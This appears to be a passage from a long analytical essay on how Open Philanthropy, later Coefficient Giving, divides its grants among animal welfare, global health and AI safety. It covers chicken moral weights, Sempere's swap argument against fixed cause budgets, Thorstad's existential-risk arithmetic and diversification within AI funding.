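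If a reform still makes a chicken's life 25% better, a dollar now buys the equivalent of about 2 chicken-years instead of 100. The table compares this with a health grant at $100 per healthy year.

| Weight of a chicken's year relative to a person's | Campaigns' advantage in 2016 | Marginal grant, later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 times | About 200 times |
| 0.33 | 3,300 times | About 70 times |
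| 0.1 | 1,000 times | About 20 times |
| 0.01 | 100 times | About 2 times |
| 0.002 | 20 times | About 0.4 times |

The two causes now break even at a weight of about 0.5%, up from 0.01% in 2016. The 2016 figure was so low that almost anyone who cared about chickens at all would have preferred the campaigns.

### How much a chicken counts

The 0.33 in the table comes from Rethink Priorities, whose researchers spent May 2021 to October 2022 comparing species. According to Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained*, they reviewed 90 traits in 11 species and estimated that chickens have around 33% of the human welfare range and pigs around 52%. A welfare range is the distance between the best and the worst an animal can feel, so it has to be combined with an estimate of how well the animal is living.

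The 33% is a median, and the interval around it runs from 0.2% to 87%. Health grants are more cost-effective than chicken campaigns at the bottom of that interval, but the campaigns are almost 180 times as cost-effective at the top. Rethink Priorities calls its estimates the best available, but still placeholders. Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, considers the project the most comprehensive attempt so far to estimate moral weights, but thinks many effective altruists trust its numbers too much.

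People who use the same weights still reach very different answers. Vasco Grilo estimated that chicken campaigns have about 1,500 times the value of GiveWell's charities, while Laura Duffy's work for Rethink Priorities implied about 60 times and an online tool from the same group gave about 35. The estimates depend heavily on how bad life in a conventional shed is. In a 2024 comment on Open Philanthropy's annual review, Grilo accepted Oehlsen's figure of one-fifth and still concluded that a marginal campaign did 680 times as much good as the organisation's bar required. Those figures imply that improving one chicken-year is worth about 1.7 healthy years of human life. For an animal with a third of a person's welfare range, this is possible only if severe pain is many times worse than ordinary good health is good.

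### The case for giving animals most of the near-termist money

Simnegar used the 33% figure to conclude that the average cage-free campaign did about 1,000 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities. Even if the marginal campaign did only a tenth as much good per dollar as the average one, it would still do 100 times as much as those charities. Yet Open Philanthropy had given animal welfare an average of only 17% of its near-termist funding each year. Simnegar proposed raising this share to a majority over several years, slowly enough for new projects to absorb the money.

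Much of the post examines what a funder would have to believe to resist this conclusion. The funder could hold that pleasure and pain are a tiny part of what makes a human life go well, compared with love, knowledge or friendship. This would cancel a 1,000-fold advantage only if pleasure and pain made up no more than 0.1% of human welfare. Simnegar found that hard to believe, because people in severe chronic pain will accept a serious risk of death for a chance of a cure. Or the funder could hold that a unit of human welfare counts 1,000 times as much as the same unit in an animal, just because it is human. But every trait that might justify this multiple, such as intelligence or speech, is one some people lack.

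These arguments are strong if the gap is 1,000-fold but much weaker if it is 70-fold. A 70-fold gap disappears if a funder believes that pleasure and pain make up a tenth of human welfare and that human welfare counts seven times as much as a chicken's. Many thoughtful people hold views like that. Berger had said he did not find the view that only pleasure and pain matter very compelling, but he accepted that giving it more weight would mean doing more for farm animals.

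Simnegar also argued that controversy was no reason to deny animals a majority of the near-termist money. Open Philanthropy gave most of its long-termist money to AI risk in 2017, 2019 and 2021, although many reasonable people doubted that AI was dangerous. The comparison is fair on controversy, but long-termist causes compete by one standard, while Open Philanthropy treated concern for animals as a separate worldview with its own budget.

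### What Open Philanthropy answered

Oehlsen wrote that her organisation estimated the gap between marginal animal and human grants at less than tenfold. She considered even a tenfold gap well within the margin of error. She said the most important inputs were moral weights, whether suffering is worse than happiness is good, and how many more chickens than people a marginal grant affects.

The one-fifth explains only a little of this disagreement. It reduces Simnegar's 1,000 to 200, a smaller cut than the tenfold one the post had already allowed for. The other inputs must therefore reduce the advantage by at least another factor of 20. Oehlsen said that Open Philanthropy used lower moral weights than Rethink's, based partly on earlier work by its own researcher Luke Muehlhauser. She said it also used a narrower range between good and bad lives than Grilo's. She declined to publish the numbers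 because staff were very unsure of them and she did not want people to read too much into them.

That caution is understandable, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether the lower weights come from a better argument or from discomfort with the conclusion. In 2021, Open Philanthropy paid Rethink Priorities $315,500 for research on moral weights, partly to help it prioritise across causes. One commenter was puzzled that the organisation then seemed to give the results no weight. Another replied that research can be worth buying even if it changes an allocation only slightly.

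A commenter also gave a substantive reason to distrust the weights. Rethink expressed each animal's welfare as a fraction of a fixed human value, and this choice of unit favours small animals, much as measuring in human lives favours hens. It also means that the possibility that moral weight grows with the amount of computation in a brain has little effect on the results. Rethink's researchers replied that intelligent animals might need less intense pain to learn what to avoid, so greater intelligence could lower an animal's moral weight as well as raise it. They accepted that the choice of unit deserved more work.

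Uncertainty is a weak defence of the existing split. If animal grants look several times better and the error could go either way, a funder maximising expected value would move some money towards animals while it kept investigating. Oehlsen's defence was instead that Open Philanthropy equalised marginal returns within health and within animal welfare, used something like worldview diversification between them, and had not decided whether to equalise returns across the two. She also admitted that staff had not stress-tested their methods for consistency in such comparisons. She hoped to think more about the question in 2024, but when Grilo raised it again that year, a member of Open Philanthropy's communications team cited her earlier comment as the best summary of its thinking.

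### How both sides can lose

Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, raised an objection that does not depend on knowing how much a chicken's welfare is worth. The last grant a funder makes in each of two causes implies an exchange rate between them. If the last $1 million for health gains 10,000 healthy years and the last $1 million for chickens improves 8 million chicken-years, the funder is acting as though one healthy year were worth about 800 chicken-years. If each cause has a fixed budget, that rate changes whenever the available grant opportunities change.

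Suppose a health bucket and an animal bucket each get the same budget two years in a row. In the second year, a new vaccine lets health grants achieve more per dollar, while it becomes harder to persuade companies to treat animals better.

| | Last $1 million for health | Last $1 million for chickens | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10,000 healthy years | 8 million chicken-years | 800 chicken-years per healthy year |
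| Year 2 | 20,000 healthy years | 5 million chicken-years | 250 chicken-years per healthy year |

Suppose the funder moves $1 million from the health bucket to the animal bucket in the first year and moves $1 million back in the second. Health loses 10,000 healthy years and then gains 20,000. Animals gain 8 million chicken-years and then lose 5 million. The funder's total spending in each year is unchanged, but it has bought 10,000 more healthy years and 3 million more chicken-years. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, because at least one side gains and neither loses. If the funder keeps the budgets fixed, it gives up both gains.

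A swap can help both causes even if the same year is better for both. Suppose the last $1 million in the second year bought only 5,000 healthy years or 2 million chicken-years, an implied rate of 400 chicken-years per healthy year. Moving $1 million from health to animals in the first year and $3 million from animals to health in the second would still produce a net gain of 5,000 healthy years and 2 million chicken-years. Some swap helps both causes whenever the two years' rates differ, although moving money narrows the difference until no gain is left.

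Sempere's objection is more limited than Simnegar's because it concerns changes in the implied rate rather than its level. If the rate were 800 in both years, no swap could help both sides, even if a critic was sure that 800 was the wrong number.

It also applies most directly to a funder with fixed annual budgets. The 2018 plan divided capital, and the funder could time each bucket's spending separately. In the example, it could save $1 million of the health bucket for the second year and spend $1 million of the animal bucket early. Both buckets would get the same gains without a trade. If the funder moved each bucket's money between years until the bucket's last dollar did equally well in every year (after allowing for investment returns), the exchange rate between the buckets would stop drifting.

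Coefficient Giving has recently shifted health money between years on a large scale. It described the increase in its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations as a one-off surge, made because it expected much more outside funding later. Spending within a cause is not always this flexible. Open Philanthropy gave its specialists stable yearly budgets, which make it harder to move money between years, a problem that dividing the capital should have solved.

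### Trading, refusing to compare and leaving budgets alone

If the buckets cannot shift their own money freely, they could trade. This fits Open Philanthropy's own theory, since it suggested in 2018 that worldviews might make deals. Sempere objected that the agreed rate would be "dangling", because it would depend on how hard each side bargained. In the example, if the animal bucket receives $1 million in the first year, both sides gain from any repayment between $500,000 and $1.6 million. Neither worldview gives a reason to choose one amount in that range over another. A repayment of $500,000 gives animals the whole gain, 5.5 million chicken-years, while $1.6 million gives health the whole gain, 22,000 healthy years.

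Sempere would rather have the funder decide how much it values each outcome and apply those values everywhere. This would work for someone who can settle on such values. A commenter replied that a person can be drawn to several value systems at once, and on reflection would do something like dividing money between them. Even an arbitrary trade would be better for both sides than none, so the lack of a principled exchange rate is a poor reason to refuse one. But Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published any example of a trade between its buckets.

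Another reply is that no exchange rate exists because, as Coefficient Giving argues, worldviews often share no scale. This works against Simnegar's argument, which depends on comparing a chicken's welfare with a person's. It does not answer Sempere, because the swap compares healthy years only with healthy years and chicken-years only with chicken-years. A funder can reasonably accept less by one standard to get more by another, but in the example it gets less by both.

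A funder that took every such gain would end up behaving as if it had a fixed exchange rate, even if it believed that none existed. The sizes of its budgets would determine the rate. If it moved money from chickens to health, the last dollar spent on health would do less good and the last dollar spent on chickens would do more, so gaining another healthy year would mean giving up more chicken-years. The funder would not have to claim that this rate measured the true worth of a chicken, and it could still change the rate deliberately if its moral views changed.

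The most practical reply is that constant reallocation has drawbacks. Open Philanthropy defended stable budgets in 2018 partly because each cause's specialist knew the grants in that cause, while few people knew several causes well. Comparing every grant with every other would have meant pooling all that knowledge. Oehlsen also wanted to give programme staff long notice of any change. Trades also depend on forecasts. If health grants in the second year gained only 8,000 healthy years per $1 million, the health bucket would end up 2,000 healthy years worse off.

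These costs justify ignoring small differences between years, but not one as large as the difference between 800 and 250. Oehlsen's margin of error matters less here than it seems to, because most of it comes from moral weights. If staff have overvalued chickens tenfold in both years, the mistake cancels out when they compare one year's chicken grants with the next year's. Sempere guessed that better estimates would cost less than $10 million. For an organisation that gives $1 billion a year, a 1% improvement in one year's grants would pay for that.

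### The same test with AI in the split

Sempere described estimation as fairly advanced in global health, new in animal welfare and very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future. A grant for AI research funds speculative work that might not reduce the risk of catastrophe and could increase it. The exchange rate between an AI grant and a healthy year of life is therefore unknown, so nobody can tell whether it has changed from year to year.

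The lower bar of July 2026 raised the accepted price of a healthy year from about $50 to about $100, so the last dollar spent on health became half as useful. If the last AI dollar also became half as useful, the exchange rate between the two stayed the same. Such a fall is plausible, because AI spending was on course to almost triple. But staff also believed that AI opportunities had improved, so the last AI dollar might have been as useful as before. In that case, both sides would have gained if AI had given health $1 million before the change and received $1.5 million afterwards. Health would have gained 20,000 healthy years and lost 15,000, and AI would have had an extra $500,000 to spend equally well. If the last AI dollar had instead become much less than half as useful, the opposite swap would have helped both. Staff cannot tell which swap would have helped without an estimate for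 AI.

Open Philanthropy has sometimes adjusted the split between causes in a way that tends to keep their exchange rates steady. Its available assets fell by half in the early 2020s and then recovered half of the loss. Berger argued in Open Philanthropy's review of 2023 that the decline should reduce funding for health and wellbeing more than funding for catastrophic risks, because more health grants are close to the funding bar. If a funder raises both bars by the same proportion, the cause with more grants just above its bar loses more money, but the exchange rate between the last dollars spent in each cause stays the same. The funder must judge how quickly returns fall in each cause, but does not need to estimate how many healthy years an AI grant is worth.

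Oehlsen's margin of error becomes a bigger problem when AI is included. If a tenfold gap between chickens and people is too uncertain to act on, a hundredfold gap between AI and health might be as well. Almost no estimate could then justify moving money between those buckets, and the split would stay where the funders first set it by judgement.

Staff could still check whether funding decisions within the AI bucket were consistent over time. They could take the weakest AI grants approved in 2026 and the strongest ones rejected in 2024, hide the dates, and ask experienced grantmakers to rank them. If the grantmakers usually ranked the rejected grants higher, the organisation spent too little on AI in 2024 or too much in 2026, by its own long-termist standard.

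## Does worldview diversification give AI too much, too little, or the wrong kind of money?

Critics of AI's share of the funding can't compare returns the way Simnegar did for animal welfare, so they argue about how long civilisation could last, how soon transformative AI will arrive, and who should choose the grants.

### The case for giving AI more

Many long-termists hold a view that makes dividing the money look like a serious mistake. Nick Bostrom imagined Earth supporting a billion people at a time for another billion years. If each lives for a century, that is 10¹⁶ future lives, so lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point saves 100 million lives in expectation. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimated that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids saved lives at an expected cost of 14 cents each. At that price, the $5,000 that saves one life from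 malaria could have saved about 36,000. The philosopher David Thorstad cites both figures in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) as examples of the claims he wants to challenge.

A critic can argue for more AI funding without counting future people. Suppose Tuna and Moskovitz have $21 billion to give and spend half of it on AI. Under Karnofsky's ratio, ten times the money does twice the good, so half the money does 81% as much good as the full sum. If the full sum would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, half would lower it by 0.81 points. The 0.19-point difference equals about 15 million expected lives among the 8 billion people alive today. The other $10.5 billion would save about 2 million lives at $5,000 per life. Dividing the money saves more lives only if spending all of it on AI would lower the risk by less than about 0.14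 percentage points.

Short timelines make the argument more pressing, because a health charity can still use money in 2040, while AI safety work may be too late by then. The long-termist bucket could borrow from the health bucket now and repay it later. But children would die of malaria in the meantime, and the repayment might do little good, because far fewer people may need help if AI goes well, and there may be nobody left to help if it goes very badly. If there is an even chance that the repayment will be useless, the health bucket should get back at least $2 million for every $1 million it lends, before investment returns.

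Coefficient Giving replies that it finds several worldviews plausible, and that it might choose differently if it came to believe one overwhelmingly dominated. This does not answer the argument about people alive today, which doesn't depend on unusual moral beliefs. A better reply is that more money would not have bought much more safety, since the AI programme has been short of staff and projects. But Berger wrote in March 2026 that his organisation still faced some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews. Funding other causes therefore sometimes leaves less money for AI, and that loss will grow as the AI team does.

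### How much the far future adds

Thorstad accepts most of the long-termists' ethics for the sake of argument and disputes their arithmetic. In Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023), every century of human life has the same value v, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. A funder removes a fraction f of this century's risk, which raises the chance of survival by f × r. At a constant risk r, civilisation lasts about 1/r centuries on average, so the future that the funder protects is worth v/r. The expected gain is

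f × r × (v/r) = f × v

and the level of risk cancels out. Halving a 20% risk is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving a 2% risk. People who think the danger is high have more of it to remove, but they also have a shorter future to save.

Long-termists often believe that existential risk is high and that the future is vast. Toby Ord, for example, puts the risk this century at one in six. If the risk stayed at 20% every century, the future would be worth only about five centuries. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting Bostrom's billion years, the risk would have to stay below about two in a million per century.

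This correction removes the enormous multiplier from the case for AI grants, but it does not show that they are worse than health grants. That still depends on how much they reduce the risk of extinction. Five centuries with 10 billion people alive contain 5 trillion years of life, so a $10 million grant that lowers the risk by one in a million gains 5 million of those years, at $2 each. Thorstad's benchmark for global health is about $100 per year of life. If the grant lowers the risk by only one in 100 million, each year costs $200.

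The same correction greatly raises cost estimates in biosecurity, where the estimated risks are smaller. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who now runs Coefficient Giving's biosecurity work, had analysed a $250 billion programme that would remove 1% of the risk of a biological catastrophe. In one of their models, it cost $18 to $50 per year of life. When Thorstad added a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000. When he also assumed that the programme would lower the risk only in the current century, it rose to between $35,000 and $100,000.

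A pessimist can still expect a vast future by arguing that the danger is temporary. On this view, humanity is in a "time of perils", and the risk will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. The table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth.

| How long the 20% risk lasts | Value if the risk then falls to 0.1% per century | Value if it then falls to 0.01% |
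|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.4 | 3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad considers several reasons to expect such a fall and finds them weak. One is that richer societies will spend more on safety. He answers that new technology causes most of the danger and that safety technology can add to it. A system that can push an asteroid away from Earth, for instance, can also push one towards it.

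His argument is least complete for AI, which gets most of the money in this area. He sets aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single controller able to manage every other risk. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) had also limited its conclusion to arguments that do not appeal to AI. Suppose a funder gives a 10% chance to the table's most hopeful 0.1% case, in which the danger passes after two centuries. The expected value of the reduction is then about 1.7 centuries, or 17 times what it would be if the risk never fell. In 2018 Karnofsky put the chance at "easily over 10%" that civilisation, if it survived the next few hundred years, could become very large, flourishing and much more robust.

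A funder who relies on this must believe that AI is very dangerous now and that civilisation will later keep all dangers low for about a thousand centuries. Many people would also consider permanent rule by a single controller a catastrophe in itself. *Contra Thorstad*, a reply to Thorstad's work on the mathematics of existential risks, mentions an estimate that the future could hold 10⁵² people. With that many people, almost any credence in a safe future makes the stakes astronomical again, but the case then depends on tiny probabilities.

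A related criticism is that speculative estimates should not compete with measured ones. *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, a 2025 interview with Thorstad, discusses whether extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence and whether people are too quick to put numbers on things. Worldview diversification answers much of this criticism, because a malaria grant does not need a higher estimated value than an AI grant to be funded. But speculative estimates still affect how much money each bucket gets. Karnofsky proposed giving long-termist causes at least half of the capital partly because so much value was at stake. That reason is much weaker if the future is worth five centuries instead of millions of centuries, though a funder might still favour these causes because others neglect them.

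Thorstad's work therefore supports giving AI a smaller share of the money if the funder's main reason is the far future, but it is only a weak objection to funding AI work to protect people alive today. He partly accepts this, saying in Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) that "we cannot entirely diminish the importance of taking existential threats seriously".

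### When several worldviews favour AI

Coefficient Giving's head of AI grantmaking thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years. If it does, a catastrophe could easily fall within the 50 years that near-termists consider. A near-termist who cares only about humans might then want to fund AI safety too, and the buckets would no longer match distinct causes.

Coefficient Giving's current list has no clear place for this person. Its Global Health and Wellbeing worldview is built around evidence, feedback and measurable gains, so an AI grant scores poorly under it even if the grant would save the same people as a health grant. Its Global Catastrophic Risk worldview covers AI but groups people who worry about the next decade with people who worry about the next million years. The 2018 plan was clearer on this point because its near-termist bucket could in principle fund AI.

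Support from two worldviews does not automatically justify a larger share for AI, because the same reduction in risk serves both, whoever pays for it. Suppose AI work saves a life for $1,250 when the field spends $50 million a year, and returns fall by Karnofsky's ratio as spending grows. At about $360 million a year, saving another life would cost $5,000, and a near-termist would switch to malaria nets. AI spending is already well above that, so the near-termist bucket would add nothing. But if the starting cost were $125 per life, near-termists would want to keep funding AI until spending reached nearly $10 billion a year, and support from both worldviews would justify a much larger share.

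The overlap affects who should pay for AI funding even when it does not justify more of it. If all the money comes from the long-termist bucket, near-termists get the protection free. The two buckets could instead split the cost, which would free long-termist money for preventing pandemics or war.

Worldviews can also favour opposite kinds of AI work. In its November 2025 newsletter, Open Philanthropy (2025) announced two posts on why it funds work to harness AI's benefits as well as reduce its risks. Faster discovery is good under the Scientific and Technological Progress worldview, but bad under the Global Catastrophic Risk worldview if it comes from AI that is also more dangerous. Grants from one bucket could then undo some of the other's work. Tools for designing proteins are unlikely to hasten superhuman AI, but a grant that improves general-purpose models might.

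The buckets can still serve as standards for judging grants, even though they no longer sort causes well. Staff could judge a large AI grant by its effects on people alive today, on the long-term future and on scientific progress, and publish which of these effects they relied on. Readers could then see how much of the AI budget depends on claims about the distant future.

### Different views about AI

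A funder can spread its money over many causes and still make one concentrated bet within AI. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, complained of something similar in 2024, in the forum discussion of *An update from Good Ventures*. He held Open Philanthropy largely responsible for how centralised funding had become. He said it had refused to fund the development of Lightspeed Grants, a project meant to help more donors give, and that people at or close to the organisation had discouraged him from working on it. Moskovitz replied that he also wanted more diverse funding, and he accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time.

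Another commenter objected that a project paid for by Open Philanthropy would not have been a truly independent source of money. More funders would not solve the whole problem, because they could all share the same assumptions about AI.

Berger wrote in March 2026 that Coefficient Giving spreads its AI bets, supports work that seems useful in many possible futures, and has no single theory of how to make AI go well. It has since described a team under Claire Zabel that plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different dates. The organisation therefore diversifies across views about when transformative AI will arrive, but it is less clear whether its staff also fund people who disagree with them about whether slowing AI development would help or whether safety researchers should work for the leading AI companies.

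Recent growth could narrow the range of views further. Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's programme to find founders for ambitious AI safety projects, is based on the belief that many people, especially staff at leading AI companies, could achieve more by starting something new. These staff know the technology well but may share their employers' assumptions. Large awards could have the same effect. Three recent ones, to Resolution, Redwood Research and Epoch AI, total about $300 million, almost 30% of the $1 billion expected for the year, although some of the money is for later years.

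The argument for diversifying within AI is simpler than the one for diversifying between causes. Most disagreements about AI concern facts, so a funder can compare grants by how much they lower the chance of catastrophe. Suppose the funder has 60% confidence in one account of the danger and 20% in each of two others, and that a grant based on a wrong account achieves nothing. Under Karnofsky's ratio, the best split puts about 71% of the money into grants based on the favoured account and 15% into grants based on each of the others.

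Staff who hold the favoured account would probably spend the other 30% badly, because they would choose the versions of rival views that sounded most reasonable to them. To really diversify, they would have to list the main disagreements, record how likely they think each position is, and give part of the budget to people who hold the less favoured positions. Those people would need the power to approve grants the staff would reject.

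Small versions of this already exist. Manifund lets individual "regrantors" make grants, mostly of tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. One regrantor gave $85,000 towards a feature film about people gradually losing power to AI. In 2022, Open Philanthropy gave outside grantmakers much larger sums through a $150 million Regranting Challenge for work outside its own programme areas. A fund of that size for AI would be about 15% of this year's expected AI safety commitments.

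Berger doubts that moving grantmakers from his payroll to a grantee's makes giving much more efficient. He may be right, but the purpose here would be to get different judgements. The funder would have to accept some grants that his staff consider weak, and keep accepting them long enough to learn whether the outsiders had seen something the staff had missed.

### Whose preferences decide

A sceptic could say worldview diversification only describes what the donors already want to fund. In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from a handful of sub-causes that made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking, because its leaders wanted to support fewer strategies, ones they felt more committed to and had time to engage with. Good Ventures said Open Philanthropy's staff had not made this decision, and that it was very likely leaving significant opportunities for impact unfunded.

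Neither reason came from the principle, since Good Ventures did not say it had lost confidence in a worldview or that the work had stopped being good value. In the forum discussion, Habryka guessed that "limited capacity" was a euphemism for the donors not believing in the work. Moskovitz replied that he thought all of it was valuable in expectation, but that defending grants he felt less sure about, such as those for insect welfare, used up energy he considered finite. He added that AI safety deserved more of the couple's attention at that time.

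The donors' preferences therefore explain this episode better than worldview diversification does. Karnofsky's outlier opportunities principle might have favoured the neglected areas the donors left. But the division between worldviews survived. No whole programme closed, and the farm animal welfare budget stayed the same because the money moved to other work on farm animals. Either worldview diversification protected the broad split, or the donors wanted that split anyway. A cut of less than 5% is too small to show which explanation is right.

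The donors' preferences also limited the range of views within the AI portfolio. Among other areas, they stopped funding research on digital minds, which examines whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. None of Coefficient Giving's four worldviews includes this possibility, so no bucket of money was reserved for the work. Good Ventures said in October 2025 that it was open to funding this research again and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre work on AI policy. Both changes may improve the AI portfolio, but they too depended on what the donors were willing to support.

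Tuna and Moskovitz are entitled to decide how to give away their own money, but outsiders may want to know whether the principle affects their decisions. Coefficient Giving could publish the share it recommends for each worldview alongside the share the donors choose. If the donors lost enthusiasm for a worldview but kept funding it at the recommended level, that would be good evidence that the principle has an effect.

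### One funder's portfolio or the world's

New donors could change what share of its budget Coefficient Giving should spend on AI safety, even if its beliefs stayed the same. Suppose AI safety and another cause offer equally good opportunities, with returns that fall equally fast as funding grows. If Coefficient Giving wants everyone's money combined to do the most good, it should give more to the cause that other donors fund less.

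| New donors' AI giving | Coefficient Giving's AI giving | Coefficient Giving's giving to the other cause | Everyone's AI giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $2 billion | $0 | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| $4 billion | $0 | $2 billion | $4 billion |

The $2 billion row is plausible, because AI safety would reach it by receiving only a twentieth of the $40 billion a year that Berger expects AI wealth to add to American philanthropy. Coefficient Giving would then look completely undiversified, even though its grants would make the world's giving more balanced.

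It would be a mistake for Coefficient Giving to cut its AI funding before the new donors' money arrives. Moskovitz wrote in 2024 that a variety of funders had seemed to be emerging when FTX's founders began giving on a large scale. FTX then collapsed. AI work will also go unfunded if Coefficient Giving and the new donors each leave it to the other.

The 2024 withdrawal shows that other donors may fill only part of a gap. Good Ventures had hoped that others would take over some of the work it stopped funding. Rethink Priorities, which had relied on that money, reported in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* that The Navigation Fund had promised to support its insect welfare work through 2026. Its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals still had no secure funding, and its research on digital minds had no long-term funding commitments.

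The new money won't all go to AI. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) also predicts substantial new philanthropic resources, and GiveWell has grown its research staff from 38 to 79 in two years so it can direct more money. For now, Coefficient Giving's grants in both fields can build organisations able to use later donations, which makes those donations more useful instead of replacing them. The argument for moving money away from AI becomes stronger once those organisations exist and other donors are funding them.

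Whether Coefficient Giving should balance its own portfolio or the world's also depends on why it diversifies. If it diversifies because of diminishing returns, every donor's money counts and the table applies. If it divides its money among worldviews in proportion to its credence in each, because they can't be measured in a common unit, the long-termist bucket can stay the same size, but its staff should respond to new AI money from other donors by funding more biosecurity or saving for later. Other donors' gifts can't replace Karnofsky's reserve for straightforward charity, because they can't show Tuna and Moskovitz's own commitment to people in need.

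The source of the new money also matters within AI. Donors whose wealth is in AI company shares may be more willing to fund technical research those companies can use than investigations of the companies or campaigns for rules that would slow their growth. If so, Coefficient Giving could shift some of its AI funding from such research to investigations and campaigns without changing AI's total share.
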